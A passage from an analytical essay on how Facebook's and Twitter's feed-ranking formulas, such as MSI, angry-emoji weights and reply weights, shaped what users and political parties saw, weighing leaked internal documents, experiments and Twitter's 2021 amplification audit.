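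The analysis shows only a correlation. An upsetting news story may attract both clicks and angry comments regardless of how posts are ranked, and the published extracts don't compare posts from before and after the MSI change. The memo is better evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed about the incentives, ten months after the launch, than of how much MSI had changed them. According to another of Motyl's documents, the incentive arises because people engage disproportionately with content that outrages them, and the algorithms "presume that users like that content and want more of it". Meta told the BBC it was wrong to suggest "that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain", but the researchers' complaint doesn't depend on anyone having intended the result.

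By April 2019 political parties in Europe were also telling Facebook's researchers that they had made their posts more negative to suit the new ranking. An outside study of the United States, *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022), suggests that changes to Facebook's ranking may have doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to local Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The study couldn't establish the cause, and Reuning acknowledged in a comment carried by Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that nobody could without access to the algorithm. The shift also came towards the end of 2018, many months after MSI's launch, so a later adjustment is as plausible a cause as the original change.

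Facebook's own data scientists had claimed that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that the goal of the change was "in the name" and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The spokesperson was rejecting a much broader claim than the data scientists had made, and one that few people would make.

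### Deep reshares and downstream MSI

The researchers traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of what staff called deep reshares. Suppose Ann posts a rumour, her friend Ben reshares it, and Ben's friend Carla sees it. If Carla is neither a friend nor a follower of Ann, the post is a deep reshare for her. Software can count the steps in a chain of reshares without analysing the post, so Facebook would not have to decide whether the rumour was true or have a model that worked in its language. The drawback is that the change would also limit useful posts that spread through deep reshares, such as an appeal to find a missing child.

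Data scientists later concentrated on a part of the score called downstream MSI. When the system ranked Ann's post for Ben, it predicted both what Ben would do and how much commenting and sharing would follow further down the chain. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if Ben has a 3% chance of resharing the post and the model predicts that his reshare would bring in 40 points of activity among other people, the post gains 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points in Ben's feed. Downstream MSI rewarded a post for predicted activity among people its author might never meet, although many people in the 2017 survey had put little value on reshares of their own posts.

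A demotion for deep reshares lowers the ranking of posts that have already spread through a chain of shares. Removing downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) ends the boost that posts get for being likely to spread. Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after promising early tests.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then took several proposals to Zuckerberg, including one to extend the change to other kinds of content. In her April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She added that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was already making changes of this kind in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

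Stepanov's memo is second-hand but good evidence of what Zuckerberg thought, because she had been in the meeting and was telling colleagues what they could and couldn't launch. He had some reason to be cautious. The test results came from civic and health posts, and the extension would also have affected jokes, recipes and family news, where going viral does little harm. But the condition he set was flawed. MSI counted a hostile comment as a meaningful interaction, so a change that prevented hostile arguments was likely to lower MSI. The memo, as the Journal quoted it, gives no figure for how large a loss would have been "material".

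Staff did plan to test a wider version. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post that Gizmodo released, describes a one-month trial in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* sets out three treatments, which would together cover 3% of users, with another 1% as a control group:

- a speed limit on posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares
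- a demotion for reshares at a depth of two or more
- the removal of downstream share MSI from all content

The team wanted to know which of these best reduced inflammatory content, and also planned to track misinformation, "Essential Content", MSI and sessions. It intended the measures only for crises. In the comments, a colleague asked whether the evidence on deep reshares came only from the United States. Someone replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found this effective against inflammatory content.

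The spring 2020 fix also had a gap. The system could remove downstream MSI only from posts it recognised as civic, and the team wrote in the post that the software for this did not have high coverage in many at-risk countries. A political rumour that it missed would keep its boost. Extending the change to all content would have closed this gap as well as covering more kinds of post. The published post announces the trial but does not include its results.

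In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. User surveys and criticism over the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 had pushed the company toward this change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes several further changes that reduced the priority of news and civic content. The August announcement reversed the principle that engagement should decide what people see, but only for politics, whereas Stepanov's team had asked for a change that went beyond civic and health content.

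On the first of the five questions, whether anyone foresaw the effect, no published warning about downstream MSI predates the launch. James Barnes's view that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire is consistent with that, although a missing memo is weak evidence. By 2019, however, staff had described the problem, and by spring 2020 they had measured the benefit of a remedy for two categories of content. They could simply take the term out of the score. This worked in those tests, though less reliably where the software failed to recognise civic posts, and nobody outside the company knows how it would have worked on all content. Zuckerberg decided against the wider launch. The case that Facebook had partly lost control is therefore reasonable for 2018 but much weaker for April 2020, when the remaining uncertainty was about what Facebook would have to give up for the remedy,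 and Zuckerberg had said in advance that he would not accept a material tradeoff.

### The weight on the angry emoji

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes. The company told the news site Mashable at the time that it was weighting them "a little more than likes". Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger response. It also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt.

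The angry reaction was hard to interpret from the start. Some people click it because the news in a post angers them, even though they are glad a friend shared it, while others are objecting to the post itself. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, although under the formula this would show the user more posts like it.

The weight of an angry reaction fell in three steps. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weights of all the reactions equally in 2018, although Techdirt, in its rewrite of their story, wrote that only anger dropped to the value of four likes that year. Facebook gave the reactions different weights only in the last step. The right-hand column below applies each set of weights to the weekly clicks listed in a 2020 document: 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes.

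| Period | Angry | Love | Angry's share of all points from angry, love and likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1.8% |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

At the original weights, angry clicks add about 2.1 billion points a week, loves 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Anger's share of that total is about 1.8%. Its share of the whole formula would be lower, because the total leaves out the other emojis, the reshares and the comments, which could earn 30 points each. The click counts come from a single document, and people may have clicked differently in 2017. Still, anger would have had to be many times more common to drive the feed as a whole. Readers who took the Post's headline as an explanation of why Facebook in general felt angry greatly overestimated the emoji's effect.

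But an average over the whole feed can hide a strong effect on a small group of posts. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on civic misinformation, toxic civic posts, low-quality civic news and health misinformation, including content against vaccines. In an invented example, the system predicts that a vaccine rumour has a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of an angry reaction and a 1% chance of a significant comment. With weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction and 30 for a significant comment, the rumour scores 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.59. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a love and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it ranks below the rumour. If the weight of anger is cut to zero and that of love to 2, the rumour scores 0.34 and the photo 0.43, which reverses their order.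 A signal worth under 2% of the feed's points can therefore change which of two posts ranks higher.

By the time of that research, Facebook had several possible remedies. In April 2019 it introduced a demotion for posts that attracted a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but the documents don't make clear how it used the demotion or what effect it had. Staff also discovered that year that demotions could fail on posts with extremely high scores. In July a proposal began circulating to count several emojis as one like each, or not at all. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four likes each because they seemed safer. An employee called this an easy fix, with "fewer policy concerns" than trying to identify toxic comments. The proposal to apply the new weights worldwide failed at the last minute.

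A staffer later explained that decision by writing that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types", though commercial caution may also have played a part. Treating anger as worse than love meant making a judgement about emotions, and employees disagreed about whether Facebook should. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. This resembles the wish for neutrality that Narayanan attributes to Facebook's engineers. But equal weights were hardly neutral in practice if one of the emojis appeared much more often on misinformation.

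In 2020 further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook first cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 likes. In September it stopped counting angry reactions, or announced that it would; an internal post that Metz cites gives a planned date of around 1 October. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Their level of activity was unaffected, according to one document.

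The size of those reductions isn't public, and Facebook made other changes in the same package. It raised the weight of love and sad reactions to two likes and stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes. Without knowing how the test was designed, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the change to anger's weight alone. This problem affects the finding on activity less, because people who expected the new weights to reduce engagement would have expected the rest of the package to reduce it too.

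The five questions have better answers for the angry emoji than for downstream MSI, except for the last. An employee raised the possible effect in advance, and data scientists measured the pattern in 2019. Throughout, staff could change it by altering one number in the formula. When they finally set that number to zero, the change seems to have worked without reducing activity. They could not have been sure of this beforehand, but they could have tested it. The papers that Cameron and colleagues indexed include an internal test of using the predicted probability of anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions. For three years Facebook lowered the weight on anger only along with the weights on the other emojis, and nothing in the record suggests that it couldn't have removed that weight sooner.

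It is much less clear who decided here than in Stepanov's case. The 2019 proposal depended on unnamed "higher-ups" being comfortable with different values for different emotions, and the published accounts don't identify who stopped it or connect Zuckerberg to the decision. The final choice also involved people outside the ranking team. In a July 2020 document, staff wrote that they had talked to the communications department ("Comms") about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for anger would be more "externally defendable".

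## Experiments inside the companies and what they missed

Zuckerberg would widen the reshare fix only if it did not reduce MSI much, and Facebook had to run an experiment to find out. Platforms settle most ranking questions this way. A short essay on integrity work, published on Progressive Hub, describes a randomised trial for every proposed change, with each team watching its own measures, and calls those measures "the skeleton key to understanding these companies".

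A launch test lasts a week or two, and a holdout lasts six to twelve months. Both mainly record behaviour such as clicks and views. Surveys cover what behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether people felt harassed or thought a post was worth their time.

These methods detect changes in clicks much more easily than changes in how people feel. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). An effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. A large platform logs clicks for everyone, but it has to ask people how they feel. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations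 after one to six months. They cite a 2020 Facebook document in which staff described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". So if a change reduces engagement somewhat and makes people slightly happier, the team running the test will probably detect the drop in engagement but not the increase in happiness.

### Turning ranking off

In February 2018, a month after Facebook announced MSI, one of its researchers all but turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. The researcher asked in the internal report, "What happens if we delete ranked News Feed?" Kantrowitz (2021) wrote in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* that the experiment "didn't go well". According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), users had a worse experience but Facebook made more money.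 Revenue may have risen because people scrolled further to find something they liked and passed more advertisements on the way.

The extra revenue, which Techdirt presented as contrary to common belief about Facebook's algorithm, might not have lasted. Cunningham and colleagues mention a test of a semi-chronological feed from the same year, possibly the same test. Time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when Facebook ended the test. A company that wants to keep its users for years has good commercial reasons to give up a few weeks of extra revenue.

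On 6 May 2018 an employee gave colleagues a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "Probably", and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". Cameron and colleagues report that the employee considered the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", since people used Facebook less as soon as the company disabled ranking.

The employee's doubts were about how ranking affected friendship. In a chronological feed, a new friend's posts push other posts down. Ranking mostly prevents this by hiding the posts of people with whom a user has little in common, so users lose almost nothing by accepting a friend request from someone they hardly know. Befriending someone used to mean "I care about you", the employee wrote, and now it meant "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". The employee thought that this discouraged personal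 posts and that bad content could travel further through the larger networks of friends. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* also quotes the employee's concern that, if problematic content is more engaging, ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic". Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

The argument about friendship is a hypothesis, and Cameron and colleagues report no test of it. If it is right, it weakens the evidence for ranking that the employee called nearly universal. Someone who loses ranking for ten days still has all the friends they accepted while they had it. The test therefore compares a ranked feed with a chronological feed full of near-strangers, and ranking should win that comparison. It can't show how people would have used Facebook if the company had never ranked their posts.

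Longer tests partly address the objection that users need time to adjust. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms reported that users kept on chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and that these differences lasted for months or years. The chronological feeds usually still had some quality filters and rules for variety. The platforms measured only the people reading these feeds, not the effects on the people and publishers whose posts they read.

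### Holdouts for MSI and for safety measures

Facebook also tested the MSI ranking against a holdout. The leaked documents that Cameron and colleagues indexed include one called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", about users' overall response after a change in mid-2018. Cunningham and colleagues give figures that appear to come from the same research:

- In one 2018 test, MSI-based ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.
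- A 2018 survey of 100,000 people, which compared users with a six-month holdout, found no difference in general wellbeing.
- A 2019 document gave results on satisfaction, on relevance and on whether the feed showed people who mattered to the user. They were barely significant or not significant at all.

If half of the 100,000 people were in each group, the survey had a good chance of detecting even a tiny effect, about 0.018 standard deviations. The null result is therefore fairly strong evidence that reading an MSI-ranked feed for six months didn't change the average user's wellbeing much in either direction. The survey supports neither Zuckerberg's claim that the change would be good for people nor some critics' claim that it made them miserable.

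The results are harder to reconcile with Facebook's surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many users thought their feeds had got worse. Those users may have misremembered how good their feeds used to be, or the posts may have got worse for everyone. Users in the holdout had the old ranking, but they followed the same publishers as everyone else. If publishers reacted to MSI by posting more inflammatory material, the holdout would have received it too, and a comparison between the groups would have missed much of the harm.

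Another group had fewer protections than other users. In the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of people. The terms that made the most difference concerned clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience at YouTube:

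| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a holdout | Posts seen up by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube lowers the score of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and rose relative to a holdout |
| YouTube starts ranking by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks down | More users retained |

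In all three cases, a launch test of a week or two would probably have shown the opposite of the long-term effect. Cunningham and colleagues favour wider use of signals other than engagement, so they had reason to pick examples that support their view, and three cases can't show how often such reversals happen. But the cases are a problem for any theory that assumes companies know what serves their interests. An executive who rejects a safety measure because a two-week test showed lower engagement may be reducing engagement in the long run. Facebook could eventually correct that mistake only because it had run the holdout for two years.

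A holdout of this kind also exposes people to harm for the sake of a measurement. Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, describes a more limited practice in which the company delays enforcement on a small subset of posts that break its rules, for at most seven days and never for severe violations such as child exploitation. The practice concerns enforcement against individual posts, and a seven-day delay could not reveal an effect on users that takes two years to appear.

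### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

In the best-known experiment on Facebook's ranking, Meta and outside academics moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 27 July 2023. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of content users saw from untrustworthy sources rose by about 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, but their political attitudes barely changed.

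A share can rise by 70% and still be small. If 2% of the posts someone sees are untrustworthy, a 70% rise brings that to 3.4%. These users also spent less time on the platforms. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, the Facebook users saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts in total (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36), and the Instagram users about 8% more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ranked feed in this study used measures of quality as well as engagement. The experiment compared this combined ranking with a chronological feed, so it can't show which part kept untrustworthy posts down, or that engagement ranking alone protects people from misinformation. Separating the two effects would have required a third group whose feed ranked posts by engagement without the quality terms, similar to Facebook's minimal integrity holdout.

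Facebook had emergency ranking measures in force during part of the study to limit misinformation about the election. In a related objection, published in *Science* in 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed used as the comparison, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects them from it. Guess and colleagues replied that their findings held for the period they studied, and that their paper had already cautioned that the results might differ under other conditions.

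That reply adequately defends the experiment. Users were assigned to feeds at random, so the difference between the groups is a sound estimate for those three months. The criticism matters for anyone who cites the 70% as a fact about Facebook's ranking in other years. It also bears on who controls the ranking. If temporary measures reduced misinformation enough to distort a major study, Facebook had an effective way to reduce it and decided when to stop using it.

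A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and that these users were not significantly less polarised than the comparison group. But the users' friends still saw reshares, and publishers still had good reason to write posts that people would reshare. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Facebook removed reshares for everyone.

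### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's results. This is a poor assumption for a social network, especially in tests of how posts spread.

In a spring 2019 report, "Deep Reshares and Misinformation", Facebook's researchers found that people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link. According to CMSWire, the report also found that they were five to ten times as likely when the chain was a few shares longer, and twenty times as likely for deep reshares in India. Social Media Today reports that 38% of views of link posts with misinformation and 65% of views of photo misinformation came after two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of posts from Facebook Pages in general. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón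 et al., 2024) represents the spread of a post as a tree, which is wide when there is a burst of sharing at a single level and deep when people reshare what others have already reshared.

Facebook's figures describe where misinformation was, so they don't show what would happen if the company demoted deep reshares. Cameron and colleagues list a note with the results of a "Max Reshare Depth Experiment" but give no numbers from it. The one-month trial in *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* would have tested a demotion directly, on a small percentage of users in at-risk countries.

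A small trial would probably understate the benefit of demoting deep reshares. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the demotion makes a person 30% less likely to see one. During the trial, almost everyone further up the chain still has the ordinary feed, so a rumour spreads as usual until it reaches the people in the trial, and 30% fewer of them see it. If Facebook then applies the demotion to everyone, a rumour that passes through three demoted steps reaches only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the people it would otherwise have reached at that depth, a cut of 66%. An executive weighing the benefit against the loss in MSI would have seen the trial's smaller estimate.

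### The Polish and Spanish parties

Publishers' responses are harder to test in an experiment, because publishers react to how posts are ranked across their whole audience. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them about the MSI change. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said it had done this "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Metz adds that the parties felt they had to post more negative material because engagement with positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically.

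A hypothetical example shows why Facebook's tests before launch would have missed this. Suppose each of the party's posts reaches 1,000 people under the old ranking, whatever its tone. If everyone had the new ranking, a positive post would reach 800 people and a negative one 1,200. Facebook first tests the new ranking on 1% of users. During the test, a positive post reaches 998 people (990 under the old ranking and 8 under the new), and a negative post reaches 1,002 (990 and 12). The party wouldn't notice a difference of four people, so it keeps posting as before. After the launch, a negative post reaches 50% more people than a positive one, and the party changes its posts.

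| Comparison | Share of the party's posts that are negative | Negative share seen with old ranking | Negative share seen with new ranking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test before launch | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Holdout after the party has adapted | 80% | 80% | 86% | 6 points |

Half of what people saw from this party was negative before the launch, and 86% was afterwards, so the real effect of the change is 36 percentage points. The test before launch measures only 10 and the holdout only 6. Keeping the holdout for longer wouldn't help, because the effect it measures shrinks as the party adapts and people in the holdout see the more negative posts too.

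The evidence for the Polish case is weaker than the reasoning behind it. It consists of one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Poland also held local elections in October 2018 and was about to vote in the European elections of May 2019, and campaigns tend to turn negative even without Facebook's influence.

Parties elsewhere, however, told the researchers much the same. In Spain, the researchers wrote, parties had learned that "harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement". The parties claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Metz quotes the report as saying the parties felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, which makes it less convincing to blame any one country's elections. Hagey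 and Horwitz also cite an outside firm, Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weak evidence about MSI, because the 15 months began before Facebook changed the ranking, during the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, and those clashes could account for much of the increase.

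Facebook knew how to run randomised experiments on people who post. In Senate testimony transcribed by CNN (2021), Haugen said that the company's "producer side experiments" had confirmed that people create more content when their friends respond to it. The team that designed MSI in 2017 had used such experiments, with extra likes and comments, to set its points. Parties are harder to randomise, since each country has only a few and they compete for the same voters. But nothing in the published documents suggests that, before the launch, anyone looked for a way to find out how parties would react.

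### Effects that nobody chose to measure

A test gives results only for the measures the team has picked, and usually as averages. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos may be fine for most people, for instance, but a feed full of them could harm someone with an eating disorder. An experiment that measured average wellbeing could easily miss this harm unless staff had decided beforehand to look at that group. Facebook did break down its MSI results by country, which is how it found the loss of daily Android users in India.

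Staff also choose how to ask the questions. Several platforms at the workshop said they had tried different wordings to find survey questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This is a sensible way to build a useful signal, but users' answers then provide less independent evidence that the company's measures are right.

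Facebook used that question in a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth* reports that staff found users were more likely to consider posts bad for the world if they had a very wide reach. Staff trained a model to predict users' answers and demoted the posts it flagged. Users then saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often.

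The experiment worked as it should, because Facebook knew before any wide launch that the demotion would reduce objectionable content and lose the company some visits, at least in the short run. A large platform can predict an effect well when it is a direct response by viewers and appears within a few weeks. In such cases, rejecting the change is a choice about priorities.

Facebook's predictions were much poorer for effects that depended on publishers changing what they wrote. No amount of testing the MSI scale on users before launch would have revealed what the Polish party described. Facebook's researchers learned of it by talking to the parties, and reported it about 15 months after the launch. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst told Metz that such a change would need "thousands of different ways of testing it" because Facebook was "rewiring the whole network".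 That is a demanding standard, but Facebook could have anticipated part of the problem without any test. It had warned that publishers would probably lose traffic, and publishers who lose traffic can be expected to try to win it back.

Facebook could also have investigated the problem properly once the MSI ranking was running. When a whole country has a different ranking, its parties and publishers experience the full effect, and researchers can compare their posts with those in similar countries. By September 2018 Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video, so it could have started such a comparison more than six months before the report on Poland and Spain. The analysis would have been harder because the countries weren't chosen at random, but political posts are public and Facebook had all of them. No published document shows that anyone at Facebook compared how negative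 the parties had become.

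## Twitter's audit of its own timeline and its published code

In October 2021, while newspapers were reporting on Facebook's leaked files, Twitter voluntarily released a study of how its ranking affected the reach of political parties. The company announced the findings on its blog, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them that December. All six authors were employees or paid consultants of Twitter. Their article explains its methods far better than most of Haugen's documents do, but it doesn't include the emails and comment threads that would show what executives thought of the result. The suspicion that a firm releases only flattering research is weaker here because Twitter reported a political imbalance it could not explain.

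### A comparison group kept since 2016

Twitter originally showed people tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. It introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016 but left a random 1% of users on the old one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout with a random sample of accounts that had the ranked timeline. By June 2020 the holdout contained 11.6 million accounts and the sample was four times as large, for a total of about 58 million. About 12% of these accounts logged in on a given day.

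According to Huszár and colleagues, Twitter had created the holdout to improve the ranking and monitor its performance. Staff had already changed the ranking based on differences between the groups, so the audit describes it after four years of adjustments. Twitter could have used the holdout to compare political parties at any time since 2016, but the published figures cover only 2020.

The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They collected what these politicians wrote between 1 April and 15 August 2020, leaving out plain retweets. A tweet reached a user if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The researchers then calculated each party's amplification for a given day:

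**amplification = (R ÷ 4C − 1) × 100%**

*R* is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the party's tweets that day, and *C* is the number in the chronological group who did. The 4 corrects for the difference in size between the groups. (The published formula also adds 1 to *R* and to 4*C* to avoid division by zero.) A result of 0% means the party reached the same share of people in both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled its reach.

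In Canada, amplification was 43% for the governing Liberals and 167% for the opposition Conservatives. As a hypothetical example, suppose that on a given day 5,000 people in the chronological group see a Liberal tweet and 5,000 see a Conservative one. The ranked group is four times as large, so equal reach there would be 20,000 people for each party. With amplification, the Liberals reach 28,600 people and the Conservatives reach 53,400.

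These percentages don't show which party more people saw. If the Liberals had started with 10,000 people in the chronological group, they would have reached 57,200 in the ranked group and would still be ahead of the Conservatives. A chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, because it favours whoever tweets most often.

### The advantage of the mainstream right

Ranking increased the reach of every party the researchers studied, in some cases by more than 200%. This may be because the ranked timeline also recommended tweets from accounts that people didn't follow, and because people may have stayed on it longer, as people with ranked feeds have tended to do on other platforms. The differences between parties are more informative than the overall increase.

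The researchers compared the largest mainstream party of the left with its counterpart on the right in each country. Ranking amplified the right significantly more in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The United Kingdom had the second-widest gap, after Canada, with amplification of 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Excluding prime ministers and other senior members of the government, who might attract attention because of their office, changed the results little. Being in power didn't explain the gap either, because the Conservative parties governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada.

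Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that ranking favoured the political extremes. Parties such as Vox in Spain, Alternative for Germany and La France Insoumise generally had lower amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians one by one. Amplification within parties ranged from below zero to about 400%, and it was not statistically significantly associated with a politician's party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person only once, however many of its politicians that person sees. In the invented example below, each party has two politicians. Every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological timeline and 200 in the ranked one (after correcting for group size), so all four have an amplification of 100%.

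| Party | Combined chronological reach | Combined ranked reach | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: the two politicians have separate chronological audiences | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| Right: the two chronological audiences share 50 people | 150 | 300 | 100% |

In this example, the gap between the parties comes entirely from who already follows whom. If the real figures have a similar cause, ranking helped conservative parties reach more new people without favouring the typical conservative politician. But individuals differed so much that the test could also have missed a modest party effect.

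The researchers also studied tweets that linked to about 6.2 million US news articles. They sorted the outlets using bias ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, and the results depended partly on which ratings they used. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left was amplified by only 10.5%, and the other groups differed little, except that neutral outlets were amplified less. The two organisations mostly agree about right-wing outlets but disagree about left-wing ones. These effects were small compared with those for legislators. AllSides' "left" category, for instance, was amplified by 12%. Individual outlets often differed from their group, with Fox News amplified more than its category and Breitbart less.

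The finding about extremes applies to parties in parliaments. There was some sign that ranking favoured strongly partisan news outlets, but an outlet can be consistently partisan without being extremist.

### What Twitter could not explain

Twitter wrote in its announcement that it had identified what was happening, but that why it happened was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". It said it needed to find the root cause before deciding what changes, if any, to make. An earlier Twitter study of bias in its image-cropping software had already informed product changes.

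Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the work, wrote that the gap might come from "unintended model bias", from what people tweeted and how, combined with events in the world, or from both. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content* (2021) reproduced her post. According to Gizmodo, she also told the news site Protocol that users' actions might account for some of the amplification. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap.

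Researchers at New York University offered a less flattering explanation in The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). They reported that users "ratioed" conservative politicians' tweets more often. A tweet is ratioed when it attracts far more replies than likes, usually because people are criticising or mocking it. A ranking system that treats replies as a sign of interest would show the tweet to more people.

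The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because its two groups differed only in whether their timelines were ranked. The ranked group would see more conservative tweets if conservatives tweeted more provocatively, if opponents mocked them more, or if the model had learned to overestimate interest in right-wing accounts for reasons unrelated to their behavior. To test the mockery explanation, Twitter could have given a third group a ranked timeline in which replies earned no points. If the gap between the parties had shrunk in that group, replies would have been part of the cause. Neither the article nor Twitter's statement reports such a test.

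Twitter also drew a distinction that is hard to apply. It said amplification was a problem if preferential treatment came from how the company had built the algorithm rather than from how people interacted with it. Suppose mocking replies did increase conservatives' reach. Users wrote the replies, but Twitter decided that a reply should count in a tweet's favour. A supporter of the owner-control reading would call this a design choice. A supporter of the other reading would point out that Twitter's own researchers needed a large study to discover its political effect and still couldn't say which part of the design to change.

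Chowdhury's team was Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, or META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company). Casey Newton praised the team's work in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, but noted that Twitter had no obligation to do it and that an executive could easily argue against it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and disbanded the team in the layoffs that November. Later work on the causes came from outside the company.

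### The 2023 code

On 31 March 2023, Musk released part of Twitter's recommendation code. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023), he presented this as a way for volunteers to improve the algorithm and for the public to check whether Twitter was secretly hiding some people's tweets. After developers and reporters examined the code, its usefulness seemed less clear.

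The most informative part for an outsider was a file describing how the system scored tweets. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that, taken at face value, the file made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to worth 75. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, also lists a penalty for tweets that users report, with a weight of roughly −369.

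With these weights, the mockery explanation is easy to believe. The table compares two tweets, with invented probabilities and a retweet worth 1 point.

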